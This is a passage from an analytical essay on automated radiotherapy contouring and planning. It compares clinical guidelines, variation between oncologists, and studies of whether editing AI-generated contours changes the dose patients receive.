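Field-in-field uses two beams that skim the chest wall, plus smaller fields that even out the dose. Under ESTRO's rule, it scored about as well as IMRT, in which an optimiser varies the intensity across each beam. Under the RTOG consensus rule, it scored 13 points lower. An automated tool built around the simpler technique could therefore seem good at a clinic that follows ESTRO and poor at one that follows RTOG. The scores don't show that ESTRO's rule is better, because the scale doesn't penalise leaving cancer cells outside the target.

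Clinics that follow ESTRO still have to choose whether to outline the breast by anatomical landmarks or by glandular tissue. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Glandular tissue–based versus anatomical landmark–based CTV delineation in postoperative breast cancer radiotherapy*, had one oncologist outline the left breast of 48 patients both ways. The landmark target averaged 583 cc and the gland target 433 cc. Planning for the smaller target lowered the mean heart dose from 5.04 to 3.85 Gy and the share of the left lung receiving at least 20 Gy from 15.5% to 11.0%. The study has no data on whether more cancers return when only the smaller target is treated.

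For a patient with these average volumes, the Dice coefficient between the two contours could not exceed 0.85, even if the smaller lay wholly inside the larger. A network that reproduced one contour perfectly would therefore lose points at a clinic that uses the other, even though ESTRO accepts its contour.

The rules for which tissue to treat also change. After a mastectomy, some patients have an implant placed under the chest muscle. *A Retrospective Dosimetric Analysis of the New ESTRO-ACROP Target Volume Delineation Guidelines* compares the conventional target for these patients with a newer European one. The newer target always includes the chest wall in front of the implant, but includes the muscle and ribs behind it only if the tumour's position or other risk factors justify it. According to *The impact of the new ESTRO-ACROP target volume delineation guidelines*, planning studies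 found lower heart and lung doses with the newer target, though some clinicians may worry about recurrences in the deep tissue it leaves out.

In Denmark, the change concerned the lymph nodes beside the breastbone. *Patient reported respiratory symptoms and lung radiation doses* describes how patients treated from 2008 had these nodes irradiated if the cancer was on the right but not if it was on the left, where the heart is closer. In 2014, after trial results, the Danish guideline extended the treatment to both sides. A network trained on Danish plans from 2012 would learn to leave these nodes out in every left-sided patient, contrary to the current guideline.

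### The seminal vesicles and a 2 cm rule

High-risk prostate cancer can spread into the seminal vesicles, two small glands attached to the base of the prostate. At one Japanese clinic, the local rule is that the target includes the first 2 cm of these glands, measured from the prostate base. The clinic's contouring software, OncoStudio, draws the glands without applying that rule.

*Dosimetric Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Based Autocontouring Software, OncoStudio* (Kawaguchi, Hoshina and colleagues, 2026) compared three VMAT plans for each of 15 patients prescribed 76 Gy. One plan used manual contours, one used the software's contours adjusted to the 2 cm rule, and one used them unadjusted. Neither set of software-based plans differed significantly from the manual plans on any dose measure.

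The mean dose to the PTV was 0.93 Gy lower with the unadjusted contours than in the manual plans, with a confidence interval from 1.94 Gy lower to 0.08 Gy higher. That is 1.2% of the 76 Gy prescription, although Kawaguchi and colleagues describe the differences as under 1%. The mean dose to the CTV was 0.59 Gy lower with the unadjusted contours and 0.41 Gy lower with the adjusted ones, so applying the clinic's rule reduced a small difference by less than a third.

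A reviewer at this clinic could reasonably mark the unadjusted contour as needing an edit, although the edit would hardly change the target dose. The result is weaker evidence about the rest of the treatment. An optimiser is designed to cover whatever target it is given, so a plan for a longer vesicle contour can cover its target as well as a plan for a shorter one. Treating too much tissue would mainly harm the rectum and bladder, but the reported results concentrate on the targets. Fifteen patients are also too few to rule out a difference of 1 or 2 Gy.

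The clinic can easily resolve this kind of disagreement by writing the 2 cm rule into a script that adjusts every contour before anyone reviews it.

### What senior oncologists draw

Other differences are much larger, and nobody has written them down. Baier, Koelbl and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver Variation Within Planning Target Volume and Organs at Risk*, asked ten senior oncologists, each with at least ten years' experience, from six institutions in eastern Bavaria to contour the same patient. The patient had cancer of the right tonsil and soft palate that had spread to two lymph nodes, so the case is close to a real version of the tonsil example.

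The full PTV ranged from 687 to 1,098 cc, a ratio of 1.6, though Baier and colleagues call the difference nearly two-fold. The high-dose PTV varied far more, from 87 to 659 cc. The smallest had very little margin around the visible tumour, while the largest included much of the mouth and lymph node regions on the healthy side of the neck.

Most of the spread in the full PTV came from the lower neck. On one slice above the collarbones, the narrowest contour was 7.0 cm across and the widest 24.4 cm. All ten oncologists included the main node groups along the jugular vein on both sides. Four to seven, depending on the group, also included those at the back of the neck. The Danish guidelines, which Baier and colleagues used as a reference, do not recommend treating the groups at the back of the neck in such a patient.

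The participants were not told to follow those guidelines or any others, so the study measures what experienced people do by habit and gives little evidence of how far they would differ under a shared rule. It also covers a single patient whose tumour was hard to outline on CT, and the PTVs include each oncologist's own margin for set-up error. Even so, a contouring tool sold to all six institutions would have these ten people as users. An output of the average size, 855 cc, would be 24% larger than one oncologist's target and 22% smaller than another's.

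#### When a guideline exists

In 2015, an international group published consensus guidelines for contouring organs in the head and neck. In 2017, van der Veen, Gulyban and colleagues collected contours from 14 oncologists at different Belgian centres for *Interobserver variability in organ at risk delineation in head and neck cancer* (2021). Thirteen said they used guidelines, but only six named the consensus ones.

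Those six drew contours significantly closer to the reference. This is partly because the reference contours came from software trained on the same guidelines, with manual corrections. Those who had the guidelines did not always follow them.

| Structure | Consensus guideline | What some oncologists drew |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | The cord itself | The whole spinal canal |
| Cochlea | The cochlea alone, within the temporal bone | The whole dense part of that bone, or a spot that missed the cochlea |
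| Glottic area | The region of the vocal cords, inside the thyroid cartilage | The entire larynx, cartilage included |
| Oral cavity | Up to the inner side of the jaws | The teeth as well, or the lining of the cheeks |

Two oncologists who used the consensus guidelines still drew the spinal canal instead of the cord, and another drew the whole block of bone around the cochlea. Van der Veen and colleagues list all these departures as errors, which seems too harsh for the canal. The canal surrounds the cord, so limiting the dose to the canal also protects the cord, with a little room to spare, whereas a contour that misses the cochlea altogether does not protect it.

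Many oncologists did not contour some organs. Those who used the consensus guidelines contoured the cochleas in 59% of cases, compared with 26% for those who did not use them. A tool that always contours both cochleas adds work at some clinics and provides a safeguard at others.

Contouring differences can also change whether a plan passes. In plan B for the tonsil patient, the 25 cc parotid received a mean dose of 25.6 Gy, just under the 26 Gy limit. If another oncologist left out 5 cc at the gland's far edge, where the dose averages 10 Gy, the mean for the remaining 20 cc would be 29.5 Gy, and the plan would exceed the limit with the same beams. The Bavarian oncologists' contours of the left parotid ranged from 12.0 to 29.2 cc.

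### Skill and preference in dose plans

Variation in dose plans is harder to attribute entirely to clinics having different standards. Nelms, Robinson and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in external beam treatment plan quality*, gave planners the same prostate scan, contours and exact scoring rules for 14 measures. The 125 plans they analysed still varied widely in score. Planning system, technique and qualifications made no significant difference, and years of experience hardly mattered. Because all the planners had the same published goals, Nelms and colleagues attributed the variation to "planner skill".

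Optimisation software can narrow that kind of gap. In *A study on inter‐planner plan quality variability*, Lee, Wieczorek and colleagues compared three planners' plans for treating single brain lesions with the Gamma Knife, a machine that delivers focused radiation. Without the software, the senior planner's plans were better than the clinic's own and the novice's were worse. With it, all three planners produced plans as good as or better than the clinic's.

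Some differences in priorities are deliberate, however. The liver cancer study *Multi-institutional comparison of treatment planning using stereotactic ablative body radiotherapy* describes one institution that chose beam directions to keep as much healthy liver as possible free of radiation, and another that cared more about avoiding the stomach and bowel. The second institution would be dissatisfied with a tool that put the liver first, even if its plans were otherwise good.

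#### Two oncologists, eight lung plans

Differences in preference can also look larger than they are. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, Nemoto, Saito and colleagues (2025) showed two oncologists an automated and a manual plan for each of eight patients with tumours in the outer part of the lung. Neither oncologist knew which plan was which. One preferred the automated plan in five cases (62.5%) and the other in three (37.5%).

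The two oncologists disagreed less than those percentages suggest. The difference is between five patients and three, and they made the same choice for six of the eight. Both judged every automated plan acceptable, so the same plans could have served both of them, even where an automated plan was second choice.

#### Nine reviewers in one department

Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a plan is acceptable. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists* (Cagni, Botti and colleagues, 2021), five oncologists and four physicists in a single Italian department scored 65 plans for 15 patients with throat cancer. Some of the plans were deliberately mediocre. A typical pair of reviewers disagreed on acceptability 21.5% of the time. For 15 of the 65 plans, one reviewer would have treated the patient straight away while another rejected the plan.

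Two of the nine scorers scored all the plans again at least a month later. The physicist made the same judgement about whether a plan was acceptable for 97% of plans, but the oncologist did so for only 86%. Two people with identical standards would still disagree on about 14% of plans if both were as inconsistent as this oncologist, and on 3% if both were as consistent as the physicist. Between a seventh and two thirds of the disagreement in this department could therefore come from inconsistency rather than different standards. This range is rough because only two people rescored the plans.

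Agreement was highest for the automated plans that aimed for full quality. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a plan was acceptable for 93% of these, compared with 80% of the hospital's own plans. All nine reviewers had helped write the list of priorities that the software followed. This is good evidence that software can satisfy a whole department once its members have agreed on their priorities, though more consistent planning may also have increased agreement.

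#### How certain is certain enough?

Clinics can also share a goal but differ in how certain they want to be that treatment will reach it. Proton beams stop at a certain depth, so small errors in position or range can leave part of a tumour underdosed. In *Towards consensus on practical probabilistic evaluation metrics for clinical decision making*, de Jong, Habraken and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 courses of treatment for each plan, with random errors in each course. In November 2026 they reported interviews with eight oncologists from the three Dutch proton centres about how often the clinical target volume (CTV) must reach its dose goal.

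Four of the eight oncologists wanted a plan to succeed in 90% of simulations, and the other four favoured a higher figure. A plan that succeeded in 92% would satisfy the first four but fall short for at least three of the others. Opinion split largely by centre. All three at one centre wanted 95% or more, while four of the five elsewhere chose 90%. The cancers they treat don't fully explain this, because a head and neck specialist at the first centre wanted 95% and two at another centre chose 90%.

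They also differed on how much certainty they required for organs. Two considered 95% enough for critical organs such as the brainstem and would accept less for others, while three wanted 98% or 99% for critical organs. Several found the question hard to answer alone and wanted a wider consensus, which is understandable because little evidence links any of these levels to patient outcomes.

#### Judging plans that patients had already received

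In brachytherapy, clinicians place a radioactive source inside the body. Dickhoff and colleagues asked four oncologists in Leiden to judge brachytherapy plans that the hospital had already used for ten women with cervical cancer. Ten of the 40 judgements were "unacceptable". Several of these could be rejections of the same plan, but a quarter of the judgements is still a lot for treatments that colleagues had approved.

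Each oncologist gave this verdict after comparing the old plan with a new one from BRIGHT, a semi-automated planning system, and choosing the one they preferred. Dickhoff and colleagues suspect that seeing what was possible made the reviewers harsher. In five of the ten patients, the new plan was clearly better than the old one on both tumour coverage and organ sparing, so some plans may have been rejected because they were worse.

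The oncologists then met to discuss the five patients for whom their overall choices had differed. They agreed on one plan for each and decided that none of the differences mattered clinically. The votes alone would have made the disagreement look far more serious.

### Sliders, menus and local retraining

If clinics want different plans, software could let each clinic set its own preferences. LaDose's guidance settings do this crudely, with one setting for all the organs together. In *Demo*, Gao, Arberet and colleagues (2025) built a head and neck dose predictor with a separate slider for each organ and other sliders for how even the target dose should be. They work for Siemens Healthineers and its subsidiary Varian, which makes RapidPlan. The tool is a research project and is not on sale.

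During training, the program moves the sliders at random and penalises the network when its prediction ignores them. For an organ, the penalty is

|w × u − û|

where *u* is the organ's mean dose in a reference plan, *û* is the predicted mean dose and *w* is the slider value. If the reference plan gives a parotid 25 Gy and the slider is at 0.8, the network should aim for 20 Gy. Other penalties pull the whole prediction towards the reference plan, so the network may settle on something in between.

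Gao and colleagues planned treatment for one patient with two sets of preferences. Prioritising organ sparing over an even target dose lowered the mean dose to the part of the tumour-side parotid outside the target from 23.4 to 22.0 Gy, and the maximum dose to the spinal cord from 38.3 to 34.2 Gy. It slightly raised the mean dose to the lips. However, the reference plans all came from one RapidPlan model, so a clinic that changes the preferences is still adjusting a starting point set by others.

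BRIGHT instead produces a set of plans in under four minutes, ranging from those that spare the organs most to those that cover the tumour best, and marks the ones that meet every aim in the protocol. The Leiden team spent a median of 8.5 minutes choosing a plan. Information about the patient, such as a large remaining tumour, influenced the choice in four of ten cases. The team missed some good options. For one patient, the set contained a plan that was better than the hospital's own on every aim, but nobody looked far enough through the set to find it.

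Local retraining fits the software most closely to a clinic, because the software learns directly from the clinic's own plans. Nemoto and colleagues, who trained their network on data from one Japanese hospital, suggest that other hospitals may need models trained on their own data. MD Anderson's retrained contouring network learned a breast contour that the hospital had stopped using.

The main objection to this flexibility, as that example suggests, is that a clinic whose planners leave the parotid dose higher than necessary will train software to do the same, faster and for every patient. If Leiden retrained its planning software on the ten plans in its study, the software would learn from half of them to accept a worse plan than it could have produced. A slider has a similar weakness, since a physician can set it to reproduce an old habit.

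In *A knowledge based approach to improving and homogenizing intensity modulated radiation therapy*, software matched each of 55 prostate patients at a community hospital with a similar patient from a larger institution's 132 plans, then adapted the matched patient's plan. This could spread good planning to clinics that lack it, but it would also replace any sensible local preferences with the larger institution's.

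### Telling a choice from a habit

A legitimate preference gives up one thing to gain another. Before a clinic tunes software to its own plans, it could therefore use an optimiser to check, for a sample of past patients, whether any new plan is at least as good as the delivered one on every goal in the protocol and clearly better on at least one.

Neither plan A nor plan B for the tonsil patient beats the other in this comparison, because A covers the target better and B spares the parotid. Suppose the clinic had delivered a plan C with the same target coverage as plan B but higher doses to the spinal cord (maximum 44 Gy) and the parotid (mean 28.5 Gy). The clinic should not use plan C to train software unless someone can name an advantage of it that the protocol leaves out.

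Protocols are incomplete. In Leiden, some oncologists criticised a BRIGHT plan because much of the dose came from a needle close to the sigmoid colon. The colon moves between treatments, so the plan carried a risk that its numbers did not reflect. A planner may therefore be right to avoid such needles, even if the plan then looks less efficient by those numbers.

A stated reason should also be stable before a clinic builds software around it. The clinic can test this by hiding the labels, showing the same person the same pair of plans a month or more later, and checking whether they make the same choice. Cagni and colleagues' results suggest that many requests would change. When their two repeat reviewers were asked again what they would most like to improve in each plan, the physicist gave the same answer for 46% of plans and the oncologist for 28%.

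Contours need a different comparison, because a smaller target nearly always spares more healthy tissue, and the dose alone cannot show whether the target is too small. A clinic should have a written rule for contouring, and the rule should fit what is known about where cancers spread and return. Both of ESTRO's breast contours meet this standard for now. In 2012, Danish policy was to leave out the nodes beside the breastbone in left-sided cancer, but a Danish clinic that still did so routinely would have to explain why the later trials did not apply.

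The Bavarian oncologists' choice to treat the back of the neck is harder to judge. Baier and colleagues cite an analysis of recurrences in 126 patients that supported treating more of the neck in advanced disease, and later studies that found little spread to the nodes at the back. An oncologist might still include those nodes for a particular patient, but including them for everyone would look more like a habit, and a contouring tool that left them out should be presumed right.

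This test cannot settle the Dutch disagreement over 90% or 95% certainty. More certainty about the tumour may mean some extra dose to healthy organs, so both levels can be reasonable, and no outcome data yet show that either is better. Each centre should write its level into its protocol and set the software to match, so that a reviewer can tell a faulty plan from one made for a different level.

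## Whether editing automated contours changes the treatment

Editing automated contours takes time that the software was meant to save, and some edits only replace one contouring convention with another. The work is worthwhile if it gives the patient a better dose. Editing the contours of healthy organs usually makes little difference to the dose, although the studies are too small to rule out an occasional serious exception. There is hardly any direct evidence on editing target contours, where a mistake can leave tumour untreated.

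### What Dice and surface distance measure

Researchers mostly judge automated contours by their geometry. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* (Marquez, Wooten and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 99% of studies of contouring models reported geometric measures and 23% reported the effect on dose.

The Dice coefficient, the usual measure of overlap, depends heavily on an organ's size. If a contour is 1 mm too small all round, the Dice coefficient is 0.98 for a ball with a radius of 69 mm, about the volume of a brain, but 0.59 for a ball with a radius of 4 mm, slightly larger than a cochlea.

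Surface distance partly avoids this problem. For each point on one contour, a program finds the distance to the nearest point on the other. The mean surface distance is the average of these values, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest. If nine tenths of a contour's surface is exactly right and the remaining tenth is 10 mm off, the mean is about 1 mm and the Hausdorff distance is 10 mm. A contour that is 1 mm off everywhere has the same mean but a Hausdorff distance of 1 mm.

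None of these measures takes account of dose. In plan B, the tonsil patient's 25 cc parotid only just passed, with a mean dose of 25.6 Gy. If the software wrongly added 1 cc of tissue to the gland, the Dice coefficient would be 0.98 wherever that tissue lay. Tissue added at the far edge of the gland, where the dose is 10 Gy, would lower the mean to 25.0 Gy. Tissue added inside the target, where the dose is 60 Gy, would raise the mean to 26.9 Gy, and the plan would fail.

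Maximum doses are even more sensitive to position. Suppose the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre beside the target and by 0.1 Gy per millimetre at a distance of 5 cm. Moving the edge of the spinal cord by 3 mm changes its maximum dose by about 9 Gy if the cord is beside the target, but by about 0.3 Gy if it is 5 cm away.

Marquez and colleagues found the same pattern in 287 head and neck patients at MD Anderson when they compared 4,995 organ contours from the RPA with the versions planners used after any edits. They read both sets of doses off the plan each patient had received. More than half of the contours showed no dose difference because planners had used them unchanged. Only 229, or about 4.5%, differed by 2 Gy or more on the dose measure the hospital uses for that organ. Geometric similarity was a poor predictor of dose difference. The Dice coefficient explained 9% of the variation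 in maximum-dose differences, and the Hausdorff distance explained 4%. One brain contour had a Dice coefficient of 0.99 but a maximum dose 8 Gy away from the edited version's, while a cochlea contour with a Dice coefficient of 0.61 differed by only 0.3 Gy.

Of the 229 organs, 223 lay within 2.5 cm of the PTV, so Marquez and colleagues recommend extra review inside that distance. The rule looks less reliable in their second group, 91 patients from four institutions, where it would have caught only 32 of 53 such organs. They describe the second group as validating the first, which seems too strong a claim. Many head and neck organs also lie close to a target, so the rule may not save reviewers much work.

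### How far staff move the contours

Early audits suggested that most edits were small. In Groningen, Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues measured how technologists had changed the automated contours of 103 head and neck patients during about the first year of routine use (*Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring*, 2020). The median adjustment was under 2 mm for every organ. Large changes occurred near big tumours and where dental fillings had streaked the scan.

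Some of the longest edits had little to do with accuracy. Technologists moved the lower end of the spinal cord contour by up to 80 mm because the guideline allowed different stopping points and they did not always follow it. Most other edits enlarged the contour slightly. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that the automated contours were too small because training on many people's contours had averaged and smoothed the outlines. They also found a software fault that was cutting off part of the jawbone contour, and the audit led to the fault's repair.

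*Implementation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy planning structures* (2021) reports similar results from two cancer centres. The median Dice coefficient between the unedited and approved contours was about 0.9 or higher for most organs, but 0.47 for the optic chiasm. The chiasm is tiny, so small edits would lower its score a lot, though the 95th-percentile surface distance of 5 mm suggests that some edits were real corrections.

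*Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software* (Nealon, Han and Kry, 2024), a later audit of 500 head and neck patients, looked for unusual amounts of editing. It flagged major edits in 1% of brain contours, 3% of spinal cords and 11% of left optic nerves. The causes included odd patient positions and dosimetrists who disliked the software's style. One dosimetrist edited more than the others across all organs. In 27 of 150 charts that tracked five dosimetrists, editing declined over time. The dosimetrists may have become too trusting or learned which corrections were pointless, but these explanations can't be distinguished by counting edits.

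### Plans made on unedited organs

Marquez and colleagues read doses off an existing plan, which shows how the reported dose depends on the contour but leaves the beams unchanged. To find out whether editing changes the treatment, researchers would have to make a second plan on the unedited contours and measure its dose in the corrected ones.

Bauer, Weinhold and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy*, replanned treatment for 25 consecutive head and neck patients at University Hospital Basel. Oncologists had drawn the targets and organs by hand, and a dosimetrist had planned the original treatment. The team replaced the hand-drawn organs with unedited contours from Limbus, a commercial program, and reran the optimiser with the same targets and settings. They measured the results in the hand-drawn organs, which they treated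 as correct. The maker of Limbus provided the program under a research agreement, and at least one member of the team was affiliated with the company.

| Measure | Original plan (Gy) | Plan on unedited organs (Gy) | Average change (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dose PTV, D95% | 66.7 | 66.0 | −0.7 (−2.0 to +0.4) |
| Right parotid, mean | 35.9 | 36.0 | +0.1 (−2.4 to +4.3) |
| Left parotid, mean | 34.0 | 34.1 | +0.1 (−3.3 to +3.8) |
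| Left submandibular gland, mean | 49.4 | 49.8 | +0.4 (−0.8 to +6.5) |
| Spinal cord, maximum | 42.9 | 43.8 | +0.9 (−1.3 to +10.4) |

The average changes were tiny, and oncologists judged all 25 new plans acceptable. The most consistent effect was a slight fall in PTV coverage at all three dose levels, even though nobody had changed the target contours. This may be because the dosimetrist had tuned the original plan to the hand-drawn organs, while the new plan reused those settings without further tuning. A planner could probably recover most of the lost coverage.

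However, Bauer and colleagues report doses for the salivary glands, jaw and spinal cord, but not for the larynx or the swallowing muscles, which the software drew worst. When four oncologists scored the contours from 1 (unusable) to 6 (excellent), the larynx had the lowest average, 4.1, and the swallowing muscles averaged only 1.3 in one patient. The dose results therefore support leaving some organs unedited, but mostly those whose contours needed little editing.

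*Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared automated plans made with edited and unedited organ contours. It found no significant difference on any dose measure for the targets or the organs. The sample was favourable, because the 20 plans chosen had needed only one round of optimisation, while plans for half of the 50 patients in the test group had needed two or three.

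A difference can also be sizeable without being statistically significant. The share of the penile bulb (tissue at the base of the penis) receiving at least 50 Gy averaged 46% with edited organ contours and 56% with unedited ones. The difference was not significant because the values varied so widely between patients. The software also contoured the penile bulb less accurately than any other organ, with a Dice coefficient of 0.65.

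Huang and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from their planning system rather than from good contours. The system starts from a predicted dose, and the network may predict the kind of dose it saw in training even when an organ's outline is slightly wrong. This could protect against small errors, but it would also make the system less responsive to organs that really do have an unusual shape. The paper does not make clear whether the team measured organ doses in the edited or the unedited contours. If they used the unedited ones, an organ drawn in the wrong place could still appear well spared.

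### Looking for an overdose

No patient in these comparisons could have been harmed by an unedited organ contour, because the patients were treated with plans based on manual or corrected contours. The closest case is a patient in Bauer and colleagues' study whose maximum spinal cord dose rose from 34.6 to 45.0 Gy in the experimental plan. The clinician had drawn the cord 1–2 mm wider than the software had, which forced the dose to fall more steeply beside it.

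The plan's 45.0 Gy was within the hospital's limit of 50 Gy, but the extra 10 Gy could matter if the cancer came back and the patient needed more radiotherapy. Review probably would not have prevented the extra dose. Even the worst-rated spinal cord contour in the study averaged 5.8 out of 6, so a reviewer would probably have left that contour alone.

The mean increase in spinal cord dose was 0.9 Gy, but it would have been about 0.5 Gy without this outlier patient. A clinic that saw only the averages would conclude that the dose had barely changed.

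Twenty-five patients are also too few to rule out rare failures. Even if all 25 plans are acceptable, the true failure rate could be as high as 11% with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% fail would require about 300 patients with no failures. Bauer and colleagues did no power calculation and present their results as a basis for larger studies.

*Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* (2026) has a larger sample of 887 dose comparisons between manual and automated contours of 29 organs. Of the constraint violations, 73.7% appeared with both contours, 24.6% only with the automated one and 1.7% only with the manual one. Those percentages fit a total of 57 violations, with 42, 14 and 1 in these groups respectively.

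The automated contours would have hidden just one violation, but this is limited reassurance because planners had probably optimised the plans on the manual contours. That would have pushed the dose away from those outlines, so the automated contours would show more violations than the manual ones. Had the planners used the automated contours instead, some of the 14 discrepancies might have gone the other way, with the plan passing on the software's outline but exceeding the limit in the real organ.

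The harm from an organ contour that is too large is less obvious. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* (2026) describes oesophagus contours that included parts of the aorta and spine. An optimiser would penalise dose to that tissue too, possibly worsening coverage of the target.

### What the editing time buys

*Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues, 2025) measured time, accuracy and variation at Haukeland University Hospital in Norway. Eleven dosimetrists drew contours from scratch for 12 organs in each of 20 head and neck patients. Ten people, mostly from the same group, then corrected contours from Therapanacea's ARTplan program. One experienced dosimetrist had drawn a reference set, which two colleagues and a physicist reviewed.

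| Measure | From scratch | Software, edited | Software, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median staff time per patient | 55 min | 17 min | – |
| Average Dice with the reference | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Spread in mean surface distance (standard deviation) | 0.59 mm | 0.29 mm | 0.38 mm |
| Brainstem, average difference in maximum dose | 2.5 Gy | 2.7 Gy | 3.0 Gy |
| Left parotid, average difference in mean dose | +0.2 Gy | −0.6 Gy | −0.5 Gy |

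Starting from the software's contours saved 38 minutes of staff time, or 28 minutes after allowing about 10 for processing and import. The edited contours were as accurate as those drawn from scratch and varied less. Part of the spread comes from differences between patients, so the editors were less consistent with one another than the figures suggest, but the improvement over manual work is convincing.

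The last two columns matter more for this dispute. Editing raised the Dice coefficient from 0.81 to 0.86, yet the brainstem's dose difference fell by only about 0.3 Gy and the parotid's did not improve. Søbstad and colleagues suggest that staff could review some organs quickly or skip them. But they did not make new plans on the unedited contours, so the experiment cannot show how an optimiser would have responded to the errors. Humans also made gross errors, placing two of the 2,629 manual contours in entirely the wrong place.

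Physicians seem to spend much of their editing time on trivial changes. *Comprehensive and clinically accurate head and neck cancer organs-at-risk delineation* (2022) reports that physicians took an average of 10.3 minutes to edit 42 organs per patient, compared with 106 minutes to draw them from scratch. Fewer than one organ per patient needed more than a minute of correction, and none needed more than three, so edits of less than a minute each took up at least about three quarters of the 10.3 minutes.

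A clinic could try to save that time by telling staff to edit less, but colleagues may not like the resulting contours. In *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026) studied how the five busiest technologists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute had edited contours of four structures among 195 head and neck patients. For each technologist and structure, the researchers picked the least edited, the most edited and a typical contour. All five technologists then judged these contours without knowing who had edited them.

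The technologist who edited the left parotid least received the lowest ratings for that gland, an average of 2.2 acceptable contours out of 3. The technologist who edited the oral cavity most heavily also averaged 2.2 for that structure. The best-rated technologist scored 2.8 to 3.0 throughout.

The result from Simões and colleagues is a useful warning against treating less editing as better editing, but it rests on three contours per person for each structure, and one of the five judges was consistently harsher than the rest. The study also did not report doses, so a parotid contour that the judges rejected may have produced the same plan as one they accepted. The result is compatible with the dose studies, because a contour can look wrong to an expert in a place where the dose hardly changes.

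In *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies and found that people usually agree more with each other when they edit the same automated contour. They point out that the editors may all be agreeing on the software's mistake.

Experience in Beijing shows how starting from the software's contours can shift those of a whole department. In *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran their hospital's first contouring network on 50 rectal cancer patients whom staff had contoured by hand before it was introduced. For organs, the average Dice coefficient between the network's contours and the final ones was 0.80. It was 0.88 in 50 later patients, whose oncologists had edited the network's output.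 Because the network was the same, the staff's final contours had probably moved towards it. For the CTV, the coefficient rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, which suggests that oncologists relied more on their own judgement for the target.

### Targets left uncorrected

The reassuring results for organs do not apply to targets. When an organ contour is slightly wrong, the optimiser still covers the tumour and usually spares much of the organ. But the optimiser is not set to treat tissue that a target contour leaves out, and may actively reduce the dose there. Bauer and colleagues kept the hand-drawn targets, and Huang and colleagues state that they did not test unedited target contours.

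In Huang and colleagues' study, the software left out an average of 8% of the prostate CTV and 11% of the lymph node target that clinicians had drawn, mainly at the upper and lower ends. The Dice coefficient can stay high despite such an omission. If a contour leaves a 10 cc group of nodes out of a 400 cc target, the coefficient is still 0.99. The plan's DVH would not reveal the omission either, because the program calculates coverage only for the target it is given.

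A PTV margin may cover a small omission. If the contour misses 2 mm of tumour and the margin is 5 mm, the missed strip should receive full dose when the patient is perfectly positioned. But only 3 mm of margin is left on that side to allow for movement and set-up error.

For *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) had two oncologists at an Iranian hospital outline the prostate from scratch and, two months later, by correcting automated contours from Limbus. Three experts agreed on a reference contour.

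| Prostate contours, average Dice | From scratch | Software, edited |
|---|---|---|
| First oncologist with the reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist with the reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| The two oncologists with each other | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The software's unedited contours scored 0.74 against the reference. Editing improved that score, but both oncologists scored higher without the software, even though they agreed with each other much more when they used it. Darby and colleagues describe this problem, and here it arose in the structure where it could do the most harm. Arjmandi and colleagues acknowledge that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted contours that were good enough, rather than trusting the software too much.

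Their dose results cannot show whether those contours were good enough. In the first test, they laid each contour over a plan made for the reference, using nine patients per oncologist. Coverage looked worse for the manual contours than for the edited ones because the manual contours tended to be too large in the middle of the prostate, so parts of them fell outside the treated area. The edited contours were too small and fitted inside it, which means a target contour could score better by leaving out some of the prostate.

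The second test used a new plan for each contour, and the differences in target coverage disappeared. This is only weakly reassuring, because the coverage figures appear to refer to each contour's own PTV, which the optimiser or planner will normally cover even if the contour is wrong. A better test would be to plan on the edited contour and measure the dose in the reference prostate, but the study did not do this. The hospital also used four fixed beams, which treat more surrounding tissue than VMAT, so a small omission from the contour would matter less.

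Software can also make targets too large. *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* (2025) reports that automated PTVs were significantly larger than manual ones. This is less dangerous for tumour control than making targets too small, but it gives the full dose to tissue that may not need it.

The failures Wang and colleagues list are the clearest reason to keep correcting targets. Their software sometimes included bowel beside the tumour or mislabelled a pelvic muscle as a diseased node. In patients with cancer in the lymph nodes, it also failed to extend the target to the nodes beside the aorta when other scans suggested spread there. The network had only the planning CT, while the oncologists knew about the other scans and routinely extended the target. Wang and colleagues did not calculate doses, but a plan based on the uncorrected contour would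 not have targeted those nodes.

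## Whether plans that pass a test are chosen for real patients

Most expert reviews of automated plans do not affect anyone's treatment. Reviewers score plans for patients who have already had radiotherapy or who will receive the manual plan regardless of the scores. The same experts might not approve the same plans if a patient were about to receive them.

An oncologist can approve a plan without choosing it. Plans A and B for the tonsil patient are both acceptable, but the patient can have only one, so the other will go unused. Automated plans may therefore be good enough to use even if oncologists choose them less often in real treatment.

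### Toronto's two phases

McIntosh and colleagues tested whether automated plans that pass a test are chosen for real patients at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, and published the results in June 2021. Their software learned from the plans of 99 earlier prostate cancer patients. *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an account from the hospital's parent network, UHN, describes how the program finds the earlier patients most like a new one and infers a dose from their plans. Dose mimicking then completes the plan.

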